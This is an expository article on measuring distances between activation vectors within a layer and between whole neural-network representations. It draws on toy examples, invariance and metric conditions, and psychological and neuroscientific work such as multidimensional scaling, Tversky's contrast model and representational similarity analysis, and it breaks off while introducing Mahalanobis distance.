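# Distances between activation vectors and distances between whole representations in neural networks

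## Two different questions about distance

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives from earlier in the network. Researchers often study these numbers to find out what a network has learned, commonly by treating them as positions in a space and measuring distances. They can measure how far apart two inputs are within a single layer, or how far apart two layers are across many inputs. These two kinds of distance are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same recorded numbers, and many methods for comparing layers start by calculating the distances between inputs within each layer.

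### Activation vectors and activation matrices

When a network receives an input, a layer with *n* units produces *n* numbers, which form the input's *activation vector* in that layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a plane and three fix a point in ordinary space, these *n* numbers fix a point in the layer's *activation space*, which has one axis per unit. Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of units, but the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two points is calculated the same way as on a plane, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences along each axis.

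$$\|x - y\| = \sqrt{(x_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (x_n - y_n)^2}$$

For *m* inputs, the activation vectors can be stacked as the rows of an *m* × *n* table, the *activation matrix*. Each column then holds one unit's values on all the inputs. The layer's *representation* of those inputs is the whole set of rows. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, uses the same setup. Some layers produce a grid of numbers for each image instead of a list, and these fit the setup once the grid is flattened into one row.

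Papers use different vocabulary, which causes confusion. In *SVCCA*, an influential early paper on comparing layers, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) use "activation vector" for a column, the outputs of a single neuron over a whole dataset. They warn that this differs from the more familiar meaning, a whole layer's response to one input. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, uses the familiar meaning but transposes the table, so that inputs are columns.

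### What each calculation takes in and gives back

Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, call the difference between two questions about distance crucial. A researcher can ask about points in one space ("how far apart are the activation vectors for two inputs in a given layer?") or about the spaces themselves ("how far apart are two layers' representations, considering all inputs?"). They study the distance between layers and use it to trace a network's successive layers as a path.

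A *vector distance* compares two rows of one activation matrix, while a *representation distance* compares two entire activation matrices, and each returns a single number. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe comparing layers as computing a scalar from two matrices of activations for the same examples, possibly with different numbers of neurons. The matrices may come from two layers of one network or from two separate networks. With 1,000 images, there are 499,500 vector distances inside each layer, one for every pair of images, and one representation distance between the two layers.

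Many published measures are similarity scores, which rise as two representations become more alike, whereas distances fall. Klabunde and colleagues treat the two together. The direction of the scale is unimportant for most purposes, but it matters when the number must behave like a true distance.

A toy case with four inputs and three tiny layers is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

| Input | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
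|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog | (3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (9, 0) |
| truck | (0, 4) | (−4, 0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| bus | (3, 4) | (−4, 3, 0) | (9, 4) |

In layer A the four inputs sit at the corners of a rectangle, three units wide and four high. Layer B has three units, but the last of them stays at zero throughout, and the remaining two hold the same rectangle after a turn of 90 degrees. Layer C is layer A with its first axis stretched threefold, so the rectangle there is nine wide and four high. Four inputs make six pairs, and the six vector distances in each layer are:

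| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| cat–truck | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| cat–bus | 5 | 5 | 9.85 |
| dog–truck | 5 | 5 | 9.85 |
| dog–bus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| truck–bus | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The distances in layers A and B are the same for every pair, so the distances alone can't show which of the two layers they came from. Layer C's distances differ for four of the six pairs, which changes the cat's nearest neighbour from the dog in A and B to the truck in C.

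### Why subtracting one layer from another fails

The obvious way to compare two layers is to subtract one matrix from the other and measure the size of the difference. A has two columns and B has three, so A first needs an extra column of zeros, which changes the dog's row from (3, 0) to (3, 0, 0). *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) notes that adding zeros in this way places a smaller representation in a larger space without changing its geometry.

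Subtracting input by input then gives 0 for the cat. For the dog, (3, 0, 0) minus (0, 3, 0) is (3, −3, 0), which has length 4.24. The truck differs by 5.66 and the bus by 7.07. The square root of the sum of the squared lengths gives a total discrepancy of exactly 10, even though the two layers arrange the four inputs identically.

The same calculation for A and C gives 0 each for the cat and the truck and 6 each for the dog and the bus, a total of 8.49. Subtraction therefore puts A nearer to C than to B, even though the rectangle has only turned in B, while in C it has changed shape and the nearest neighbours have swapped. That order is wrong for comparing how layers arrange their inputs, and rescaling the total would not fix it.

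Subtraction pairs the first unit of A with the first unit of B, the second with the second, and so on, but nothing about the networks justifies this pairing. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that shuffling the units within a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, changes the activation matrix but not the network's computation. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) use the same shuffle to reject plain matrix subtraction in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, and Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) call the result of subtracting "nearly always useless" in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*. Subtraction makes sense only where two layers share their axes, as some layers in some networks do.

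In the toy case, matching the units of A and B one-to-one before subtracting reduces the discrepancy only a little. The best matching still leaves a discrepancy of 8, because one of A's axes points the opposite way in B and reordering the units cannot flip it.

The evidence that individual units match across trained networks is mixed at best. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random starting points and looked for matching units between them. Some units had a nearly perfect match in another network, but for others the best correlation was around 0.3. They also found that groups of units in different networks spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces even though the individual units did not match, which is roughly how A and B are related.

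Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for matching neurons in five language models. To favour a match, they chose models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in the random seed. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in every other model over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then subtracted the correlation that a random rotation of the layer would produce. In the medium-sized model, the result exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent). The share in the small model was 4.16 percent. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training and saw the share rise from 4.74 to 5.71 percent. These shares depend on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge has no principled value. At 0.4,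 Nandan and colleagues count 11.33 percent at the last checkpoint they examined. At both thresholds, most neurons have no close counterpart, so a method that relies on pairing neurons can match only a small share of them.

### The same inputs, and a choice of what to ignore

If the columns of two activation matrices do not correspond, the matrices have only their inputs in common. A representation distance therefore requires the same inputs in both layers, with matching rows, so row three must be the truck in both matrices. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, describe the standard methods as characterizing each input by its relations to the other inputs in the same system. The dimensions then do not need to correspond.

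But the answer depends on which inputs someone picked. If we keep only the cat and the truck, layers A and C become identical, since both contain just (0, 0) and (0, 4). The stretch is still there, but it can't be seen from the remaining inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how large this effect can be in practice, using speech models and the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than the 0.0545 difference they were trying to measure. Going from five categories to twenty-eight moved the gap by only 0.005, so adding categories did not solve the problem.

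Defining a representation distance also means deciding which differences to ignore. Counting A and B as the same seems reasonable, since they differ by a rotation and a silent unit. Layer C is a harder case because its vector distances differ from A's, but adjusting the next layer's weights can compensate. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds A's two activations, which gives 7 for the bus. After the stretch, the same unit can weight the first activation by one third and still get 9/3 + 4 = 7, and the sums agree for every other input too. In general, as Cain sets out, one can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse without changing the output. This kind of change is called a *reparameterisation*.

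Raghu and colleagues concluded that a comparison should disregard such changes. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed, partly because training by gradient descent is sensitive to how far each direction is stretched. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether A and C are "the same", because the answer depends on what they want to know.

The technical term for disregarding a change is *invariance*. A measure *d* is invariant to a set of transformations if applying any of them to either activation matrix leaves the value of *d* as it was. Klabunde and colleagues list six sets that recur in the literature:

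| Transformation | What it does to the activation matrix | Euclidean distances between inputs | Angles between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the columns | unchanged | unchanged |
| Orthogonal transformation | rotates or reflects all rows together | unchanged | unchanged |
| Isotropic scaling | multiplies every entry by one positive number | all grow or shrink by that factor | unchanged |
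| Translation | adds one fixed vector to every row | unchanged | generally change |
| Invertible linear transformation | mixes and stretches the axes reversibly | generally change | generally change |
| Affine transformation | combines an invertible linear transformation with a translation | generally change | generally change |

Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear one. An orthogonal transformation turns A, padded with its zero, into B, but turning A into C takes a general linear transformation.

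A measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation to which it is invariant. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations therefore treats A and C as equal, even if the distances between activation vectors differ between the two. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) concludes that the common measures are not interchangeable, because each builds in a different assumption about which transformations are irrelevant.

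### When a measure counts as a metric

Being able to compute a number for two layers does not make that number a distance in the mathematical sense. For that it has to be a *metric*. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for any representations X, Y and Z:

- d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent, meaning that one of the permitted transformations turns one into the other.
- d(X, Y) = d(Y, X), which is symmetry.
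- d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y), the triangle inequality.

The first condition uses equivalence instead of strict identity. If rotations are permitted, A and B are at distance zero even though their matrices contain different numbers. The distance is then a metric on classes of equivalent representations, but only a "pseudometric" on the raw matrices. Lange and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote and then set it aside.

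One natural way of comparing layers is not symmetric. It uses linear regression to predict one layer's activations from another's and takes the share of variance explained as the similarity. If a layer has a single unit that copies the first unit of A, regression from A predicts that layer perfectly. Regression from that layer to A explains only 36 percent of A's variance, because the information in A's second unit is missing.

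The triangle inequality matters when there are more than two representations to compare. Suppose a measure put X and Z at distance 1, Z and Y at distance 1, and X and Y at distance 5. A clustering program could put X and Y in the same cluster because both are close to Z, even though they are very dissimilar. Williams and colleagues note that several widely used measures are symmetric but violate the triangle inequality, although modified versions satisfy it.

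A measure can meet all three conditions and still be uninformative. Lange and colleagues give the example of a function that returns 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others. This function is a valid metric, but it assigns the same distance to a barely changed layer as to one that has nothing in common with the original. They therefore add a fourth requirement, rectifiability, which means that the distance between two representations must equal the length of the shortest path between them, added up over small steps.

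## Similarity between items and between minds in psychology and neuroscience

Psychologists treated similarity as distance long before deep networks existed, but they had no activation vectors. A person can report that a cat seems more like a dog than like a truck without giving coordinates for any of them. The early work therefore started from similarities and tried to recover the points, which is the reverse of the calculation in the toy layers above.

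That work concerned items within one mind. From about 1970 psychologists also used the distances between items to ask whether two systems arrange the same items in the same way. Psychology and neuroscience therefore had versions of both questions, how similar two inputs are and how similar two representations are, well before most methods for comparing layers of deep networks existed.

### Turning judgements into points

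The usual tool is *multidimensional scaling* (MDS), which takes a table of judged dissimilarities and looks for an arrangement of points whose distances match it. In the early 1960s Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed a version that uses only the order of the judgements, so it makes no difference whether a rating of 8 means twice as much dissimilarity as a rating of 4. The program puts down one point per item in a space with a chosen number of dimensions, measures all the distances between the points, and compares their order with the order of the judgements. It then moves the points slightly to reduce the mismatch and repeats until further moves stop helping. Kruskal's measure of the mismatch is called stress:

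$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points *i* and *j* on the current map. The $\hat d_{ij}$ are the numbers that best fit those distances while rising in the same order as the judged dissimilarities. Stress is zero when the map distances are in the same order as the dissimilarities.

The order of the distances between items quickly becomes a tight constraint on their positions as items are added. Fifteen items in a plane have thirty coordinates, four of which only fix the map's position, orientation and size. The other 26 have to satisfy an ordering of 105 pairs, so the points usually can't move far without violating it.

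The axes of such a map have no meaning of their own. Given the six distances from layer A, an MDS program could return the rectangle at any angle, or its mirror image, and the same is true for layer B, whose distances are identical. Researchers often label the axes afterwards ("size", "ferocity"), but these labels are interpretations. A good fit is also easy to get with enough dimensions, because *m* − 1 dimensions can reproduce any ranking of the pairs among *m* items by similarity. A map is more trustworthy when it has few dimensions and predicts something beyond the judgements used to build it.

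### Shepard's law of generalisation

One thing a map might predict is generalisation. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light for food will also peck at a yellowish-green one, though less often. Plotted against physical units such as wavelength, the fall-off looks different from one kind of stimulus to the next, partly because equal steps in wavelength are not equal steps in perceived colour. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, replaced the physical units with distances in a psychological space, chosen so that generalisation fell steadily as distance grew. He plotted twelve of the resulting curves, from experiments on people and on animals, and they came close to a single shape, exponential decay:

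$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

In this formula, *d* is the psychological distance between the trained stimulus and the new one, *g* is the probability that the learned response carries over to the new stimulus, and *k* sets how fast *g* falls as *d* grows. With *k* = 1, the response carries over 37 percent of the time at distance 1, 14 percent at distance 2 and 5 percent at distance 3.

The distances can come from the same generalisation data that the law describes, which raises a worry about circularity. But the scaling step assumes only that generalisation decreases with distance, so the curves could have come out straight or bell-shaped.

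Shepard also found that the right distance depends on how people perceive the stimulus dimensions. Straight-line distance works well for dimensions that people perceive as fused, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. City-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, works better for dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as a shape's size and tilt. In layer A, the straight-line distance between the cat and the bus is 5, and the city-block distance is 7.

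Shepard derived the exponential shape as well as observing it. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise the assumption behind the derivation. An animal that finds one edible berry supposes that edible things fill some region of its psychological space. It knows that the region contains this berry, but not the region's location, size or shape. In one dimension, suppose that the region has length *s* and is equally likely to sit in any position that includes the first berry. The chance that it also includes a second berry at distance *d* is then 1 − *d*/*s* when *d* is less than *s*, and zero otherwise. Averaging over all possible lengths, each with its probability density *p*(*s*), gives

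$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) ds$$

If the lengths follow $p(s) = k^2 s\,e^{-ks}$, the integral is exactly $e^{-kd}$. Many other distributions give only roughly exponential curves, so the derivation explains the curve's general shape better than its exact formula.

The law also covers only the simplest case, in which the animal has learned about a single stimulus. Shepard and Kannappan point out that once the animal has tried several berries, the curve should shift towards the true boundaries of the edible region. Marjieh (2024) nonetheless describes the law as intended for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe, but a dozen curves from a few species are limited evidence for so broad a claim.

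### Tversky's case against distance

Ten years before Shepard's article, Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that psychologists should not assume similarity can be treated as a distance. A distance has to satisfy the metric conditions set out above, and Tversky tested whether human similarity judgements do.

He even had doubts about the requirement that everything be at distance zero from itself. In some recognition experiments, people mistake an object for a particular other object more often than they identify it correctly. If the chance of confusing two things measures their similarity, such an object is more similar to the other object than to itself.

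Most of Tversky's evidence concerned symmetry. People say that an ellipse is like a circle and that a son resembles his father, but seldom the reverse. Tversky gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, in which one country was more prominent than the other, and asked which wording they preferred. For one pair, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the opposite. For all 21 pairs, most students preferred the wording that put the less prominent country first.

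People could prefer one wording and still judge similarity symmetrically, so the ratings that Tversky collected next matter more. Two groups of 77 students rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. Two smaller groups rated difference instead, and they rated the prominent country as more different from the less prominent one than the other way round.

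The results of an experiment with letters are even harder to explain by idiom. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen for about a millisecond each and asked 32 people whether the two letters were identical. One letter in each pair was a known standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 percent of the time when the standard contained all the strokes of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 percent of the time when the standard was the simpler letter.

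Tversky found a similar imbalance in older data on Morse code, in which 598 people had judged whether pairs of signals were the same. Of the 555 pairs whose signals differed in length, people confused 336 more often when the shorter signal came first and 181 more often when the longer came first, with 38 ties. These data show that order matters, but they support his explanation less directly, because he had no independent way of telling which signal people were comparing with which and inferred it from the result.

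His explanation treats each item as a set of features. In what he called the *contrast model*, similarity rises with the features that two items share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

*A* and *B* are the feature sets of items *a* and *b*, and the function *f* measures how salient a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β are zero or positive. Tversky supposed that someone judging how similar *a* is to *b* attends mainly to *a*, the subject of the comparison, so that α is larger than β.

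Suppose North Korea and China share four features, North Korea has two of its own, and China has six of its own. Let every feature count equally, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5, because China's six extra features are now weighted by α, the larger weight. When people are asked how similar the two countries are *to each other*, α and β should be equal, which removes the asymmetry.

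The model's predictions depend on which features someone assigns to the items, so any experiment tests the choice of features and the model's assumptions together, as Tversky acknowledged. In one study he let participants supply the features. Forty people listed the characteristics of twelve vehicles, from airplane to sled, and another 48 rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of unshared ones. The model predicts both signs, but the number of shared features alone leaves much of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

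Tversky's case against the triangle inequality is weaker, and rests on an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba (in 1977) was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. The example suggests that the distance from Jamaica to Russia exceeds the sum of the other two distances, but judgements that only rank the dissimilarities cannot establish this. Suppose the three dissimilarities were 2, 3 and 9, which violate the inequality because 2 + 3 is less than 9. Adding 5 to each gives 7, 8 and 14, which are in the same order but satisfy the inequality. Tversky accepted that examples of this kind do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality.

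Tversky thought that symmetry held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in many more. He deliberately chose pairs in which one country was more prominent than the other, so his results show that asymmetry occurs but not how common it is. They do rule out treating straight-line distance as a direct measure of a person's judgement of similarity in every setting. The distance from F to E in an activation space always equals the distance from E to F, so a model of the letter experiment would need something more, such as weights that depend on which letter is the standard.

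### A distance with a ceiling

In 1982, Tversky and Itamar Gati strengthened the case against the triangle inequality by reporting data that conflicted with the usual geometric models. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, traced the conflict to an extra assumption of those models, *segmental additivity*. Under this assumption, distances add up along a straight path, so if *b* lies on the line between *a* and *c*, the distance from *a* to *c* is exactly the sum of the distances from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. A metric need not satisfy this assumption, because the triangle inequality only forbids the direct distance from exceeding that sum, and the direct distance may be much shorter.

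Jäkel and colleagues built such a metric out of Shepard's law. They treated similarity as a *kernel*, a function of two items that behaves like a dot product between vectors in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. Any kernel *k* supplies a distance between items:

$$D(a,b) = \sqrt{k(a,a) + k(b,b) - 2k(a,b)}$$

If the kernel is exponential decay over an ordinary distance *d*, with the rate set to 1, *D* becomes $\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-d}}$. For three points at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, *D* is 1.12 for each single step and 1.32 between the two end points, far less than the 2.25 that the two steps add up to. *D* can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Jäkel and colleagues find this ceiling psychologically appealing, and it fits the sense that beyond some point things are simply different, so that a teapot is hardly more different from a whale than from a giraffe.

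The 1982 data count against one family of distances but not others. The 1977 asymmetries are a separate problem, because a kernel gives the same value whichever item comes first.

The kernel space represents each item by its similarities to all the other items. Methods for comparing two systems, described below, use the same idea because a list of similarities does not specify the units or axes that produced them. Shahbazi, Raizada and Edelman (2016) later explored the parallel between kernels in machine learning and similarity in psychology at greater length.

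### Two examples from perception and the brain

Neuroscientists can measure neural activity directly, so they try to explain the distance between two stimuli as well as estimate it. In 2021, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Xue-Xin Wei reviewed how these distances relate to *tuning*, the way a neuron's firing rate varies with the stimulus. Together, the tuning of all the neurons in a population determines the population's response to each stimulus, and so the distances between those responses.

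Two idealised neurons might respond to the angle *x* of a line with firing rates of 1 + cos 2*x* and 1 + sin 2*x*. (The factor of 2 is needed because a line turned by 180 degrees looks the same.) A line at 0 degrees then produces the response (2, 1), one at 45 degrees produces (1, 2) and one at 90 degrees produces (0, 1). The distance between the first two responses is 1.41, and between the first and the last it is 2. Shifting both neurons' preferred angles by 20 degrees changes every firing rate for these three lines but none of the distances, because it only rotates the whole pattern of responses. Kriegeskorte and Wei write that tuning determines the geometry, but different sets of tuned neurons can produce the same geometry.

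The upper limit on Jäkel and colleagues' distance also has a simple neural counterpart. Suppose many neurons each respond to a narrow range of positions along a line, with overlapping, evenly spaced ranges. Two nearby positions excite mostly the same neurons, so the responses to them are close together. As the positions move apart, fewer neurons respond to both, and the distance between the responses grows. Once no neuron responds to both, moving the positions further apart does not increase that distance.

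The other example concerns paths, where it matters that distances add up along a straight line. In 2019, Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli asked what path a natural video traces through a viewer's perceptual space. Each frame is a point in the space of pixel values, where even smooth movement traces a sharply bent path because a moving edge switches one set of pixels off and another on. If the visual system straightened this path, it could predict the next frame much more easily by extending the line.

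Hénaff and his co-authors couldn't record the points directly, so they inferred them from how well people could tell pairs of frames apart. Three distances are enough to give the bend at a middle frame. If the steps from frame 1 to frame 2 and from frame 2 to frame 3 have lengths $d_{12}$ and $d_{23}$, and the direct distance from 1 to 3 is $d_{13}$, the turning angle φ satisfies

$$\cos \varphi = \frac{d_{13}^2 - d_{12}^2 - d_{23}^2}{2\,d_{12}\,d_{23}}$$

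When $d_{13}$ equals the sum of the two steps, the angle is zero and the path is straight. If the steps are 3 and 4 and the direct distance is 5, the path turns at a right angle. In practice the researchers fitted a statistical model to many noisy discriminations at once, but the geometry is the same.

They found that natural videos followed straighter paths in perceptual space than in pixel space. As a control, they used artificial sequences that fade steadily from one image into another, which are straight in pixel space but followed curved paths in perceptual space. The straightening of natural videos therefore can't be explained by a visual system that straightens every sequence. The result depends on the geometry they assumed. Under a distance with a maximum value, like the one built from Shepard's law, evenly spaced points on a line would look like a path full of turns.

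### The shapes of American states

All of this concerns the distance between two items in one space. In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman used the same kind of data to compare two sets of mental representations. They wanted to know whether an imagined shape resembles a seen one.

A mental image cannot be compared directly with a map, so Shepard and Chipman compared judgements of similarity instead. They had people order all 105 pairs of fifteen US states by how similar the two states were in shape. In one condition the participants saw only the states' names and had to rely on memory. In the other they saw the outlines. The two sets of judgements were nearly the same, and both followed visible properties of the outlines.

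Shepard and Chipman called this kind of match a *second-order isomorphism*. In a first-order isomorphism, an internal representation resembles the thing it represents, so the representation of a square would itself be square. A second-order isomorphism requires only that the relations between representations match the relations between the things they represent. For example, the representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

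The experiment does not show what form the remembered shapes take. A person who stored a mental picture of Colorado and a person who stored the phrase "nearly a rectangle" might order many of the pairs similarly. This is a serious gap in a dispute about whether people think in pictures, but it is an advantage when comparing systems, because the method works even if the two systems store things in completely different ways.

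### Representation as representation of similarities

Shimon Edelman turned second-order isomorphism into a general theory of visual representation in 1998, under the slogan that representation is representation of similarities. Many theories of vision had assumed that the brain reconstructs the geometry of the objects it sees. Edelman pointed out that people are rather bad at this and misjudge, for example, the slant and curvature of surfaces. But in experiments with computer-generated shapes, their judgements of similarity recovered the pattern in which the experimenters had varied the shapes. Edelman argued that we should expect this if the visual system preserves the similarities among shapes rather than copying each shape.

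Edelman also proposed a mechanism in which each of a small set of detectors responds most strongly to one reference shape, and less strongly the more a stimulus differs from it. A new shape produces a list of responses, one per detector, that together identify the shape, much as bearings to several landmarks identify a position on a map. A camel might excite a horse detector strongly, a cow detector a little less and a car detector hardly at all. This list is effectively an activation vector, and to measure similarity Edelman started with the Euclidean distance between two such lists. To accommodate Tversky's asymmetries, he later weighted each response by how well that detector distinguishes the second item of the comparison from other stimuli.

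Edelman compared systems by measuring how far apart the items are within each system and then checking whether the two sets of distances agree. He distinguished several degrees of agreement. The weakest requires only that different items stay different, a stronger one requires each item to keep its nearest neighbour, and the strongest requires all the distances to keep their order. In the toy example, going from layer A to layer C meets the weakest requirement, since all four inputs remain distinct, but not the next, since the cat's nearest neighbour changes.

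Under the strongest condition, a mapping must preserve the order of distances everywhere in a space, so it can only rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly rescale that space. Choosing to compare systems by their distances therefore also means choosing which transformations the comparison ignores.

As a theory of perception, the thesis faces a difficulty because it needs a measure of similarity in the outside world, and shapes have no built-in measure. Edelman accepted that there may be no uniquely correct space of shapes, but argued that the exact choice is not critical. Comparisons between two brains or two networks can avoid the problem because both sets of distances come from inside a system.

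### Could two differently wired networks mean the same thing?

In philosophy, the same idea served as a reply to an objection about meaning. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are positions in a space of neural activity, with one axis per neuron, and that two concepts are similar in content when their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that comparing concepts this way only makes sense within a single brain. No two people have the same neurons, so their concepts lie in different spaces, and there is no distance between points in different spaces.

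Churchland could reply that two axes correspond when they stand for the same property, such as redness or size, but this assumes the sameness of content that his theory was supposed to explain. This is the problem of unmatched columns from the previous section. Unless someone can say how differently wired networks share content, Churchland's account implies that no two people ever think the same thought.

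Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a solution in a conference paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and then in a longer article in 2000. They argued that a theory of representation for neural networks has to allow networks with different wiring to have the same, or at least similar, content. Their method ignores the axes and calculates, for each network, the distance between every pair of activation vectors that the hidden units (the units between input and output) produce for the same set of inputs. It then correlates the two lists of distances. One network can have three hidden units and the other ten, since the same inputs give lists of the same length.

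Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks they had trained to sort colours into categories. The networks received the colours in different numerical encodings and had different numbers of hidden units, so neither their input units nor their hidden units corresponded one to one. After training, the distances between hidden activations agreed well across networks, and they concluded that the networks had reached similar internal states. Varying the encodings was a sensible precaution, since with a single encoding the distances might have agreed simply because each hidden layer preserved those already present in the input.

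The shared task might still explain the correlation, however. Training a network to categorise colours tends to push different categories apart and draw members of the same category together, so two networks that have learned the task will have correlated distances for that reason alone. Churchland might accept this, since he could say that having similar concepts just is having learned the same categories. But a high correlation might then reflect the broad categories and give little information about finer distinctions.

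Fodor and Lepore's objection is still partly right, as the toy example shows. Suppose another network's vectors match those in layer A, except that the cat and the dog have changed places, and so have the truck and the bus. All six distances would stay the same, because a rectangle looks the same after a reflection. The two layers would therefore look identical in a comparison of distances, even though one responds to cats exactly as the other responds to dogs. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but the example shows that distances between vectors describe how items relate and may not determine which item is which. The experimenter supplies that information by keeping the rows in order. Laakso and Cottrell therefore showed how to measure similarity between networks without matching their axes. Philosophers have continued to work on whether such similarity amounts to shared meaning. Townsend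 (2023), for instance, extends their method to test several theories on which a representation works by having the same structure as what it represents.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists faced the matching problem in practice. Electrodes record single neurons, while functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood flow in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. A computational model has units that need not correspond to either. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) identified the need to define this correspondence as an obstacle to testing models against brain data, and proposed a method that does not require defining one.

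Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves four steps:

1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each system, calculate the dissimilarity between the patterns for every pair of stimuli. A common choice is one minus the correlation between the two patterns, which ignores differences in their overall level of activity.
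3. Arrange these values in a dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per stimulus.
4. Correlate the entries of the two matrices, usually by rank.

The method only needs to match stimuli by their labels, so it never pairs a neuron with a voxel or a unit. With 50 stimuli, the matrix is 50 by 50 whether it comes from 300 voxels or from a model with a million units. Laakso and Cottrell had done essentially the same thing with their colour networks, and the reasoning goes back to Shepard and Chipman.

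Later in 2008, Kriegeskorte and a larger group used RSA to compare humans and monkeys, focusing on the inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. Four people viewed 92 images of faces, bodies, animals, plants, places and artefacts in an fMRI scanner, and the analysis used 316 voxels. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 neurons in two animals that had seen the same images. No one knew which neurons corresponded to which voxels, or even which patches of cortex corresponded across the two species. The species could still be compared because the 92 images form 4,186 pairs, and each pair had one dissimilarity in each species.

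The two sets of dissimilarities correlated at 0.49, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the other. Some of the remaining variance is surely due to noise in both kinds of recording, and fMRI also combines signals from neurons that electrodes can record separately. In both species, the images fell into two main clusters, animate and inanimate, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate ones.

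Kriegeskorte and his co-authors found that, within categories, the dissimilarities also matched between the species, so the division between animate and inanimate things does not explain the whole correlation, whereas broad categories might explain the result for the colour networks. The 4,186 pairs are not independent evidence, because each image appears in 91 of them. To test statistical significance, the researchers therefore shuffled the image labels many times and compared the real correlation with those from the shuffled labels.

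In a review the following year, *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) described the underlying question as whether corresponding codes in humans and monkeys convey the same information. The dissimilarity matrix suits that question because it describes how easily the stimuli can be told apart and leaves out what individual neurons do, as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) explain in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how either brain produces its responses. The pairs of line-detecting neurons described earlier had identical distances but different tuning. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that some of the contradictory findings about deep networks and primate vision could have arisen because researchers wrongly inferred similar mechanisms from similar matrices.

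## Distances between activation vectors in one layer

Each entry in a dissimilarity matrix is a distance between two vectors, so anyone using RSA has to choose a distance formula, as does anyone comparing just two inputs. Most work uses Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance. Which inputs count as close can depend on the measure, and two of the three measures can change when someone rewrites a network's weights without changing its outputs.

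### Three formulas

Euclidean distance, $\|x-y\|$, is the straight-line distance used so far. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, seen from the origin:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and one minus the cosine is the usual way to turn it into a dissimilarity. Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of the data into account:

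$$d_M(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y)}$$

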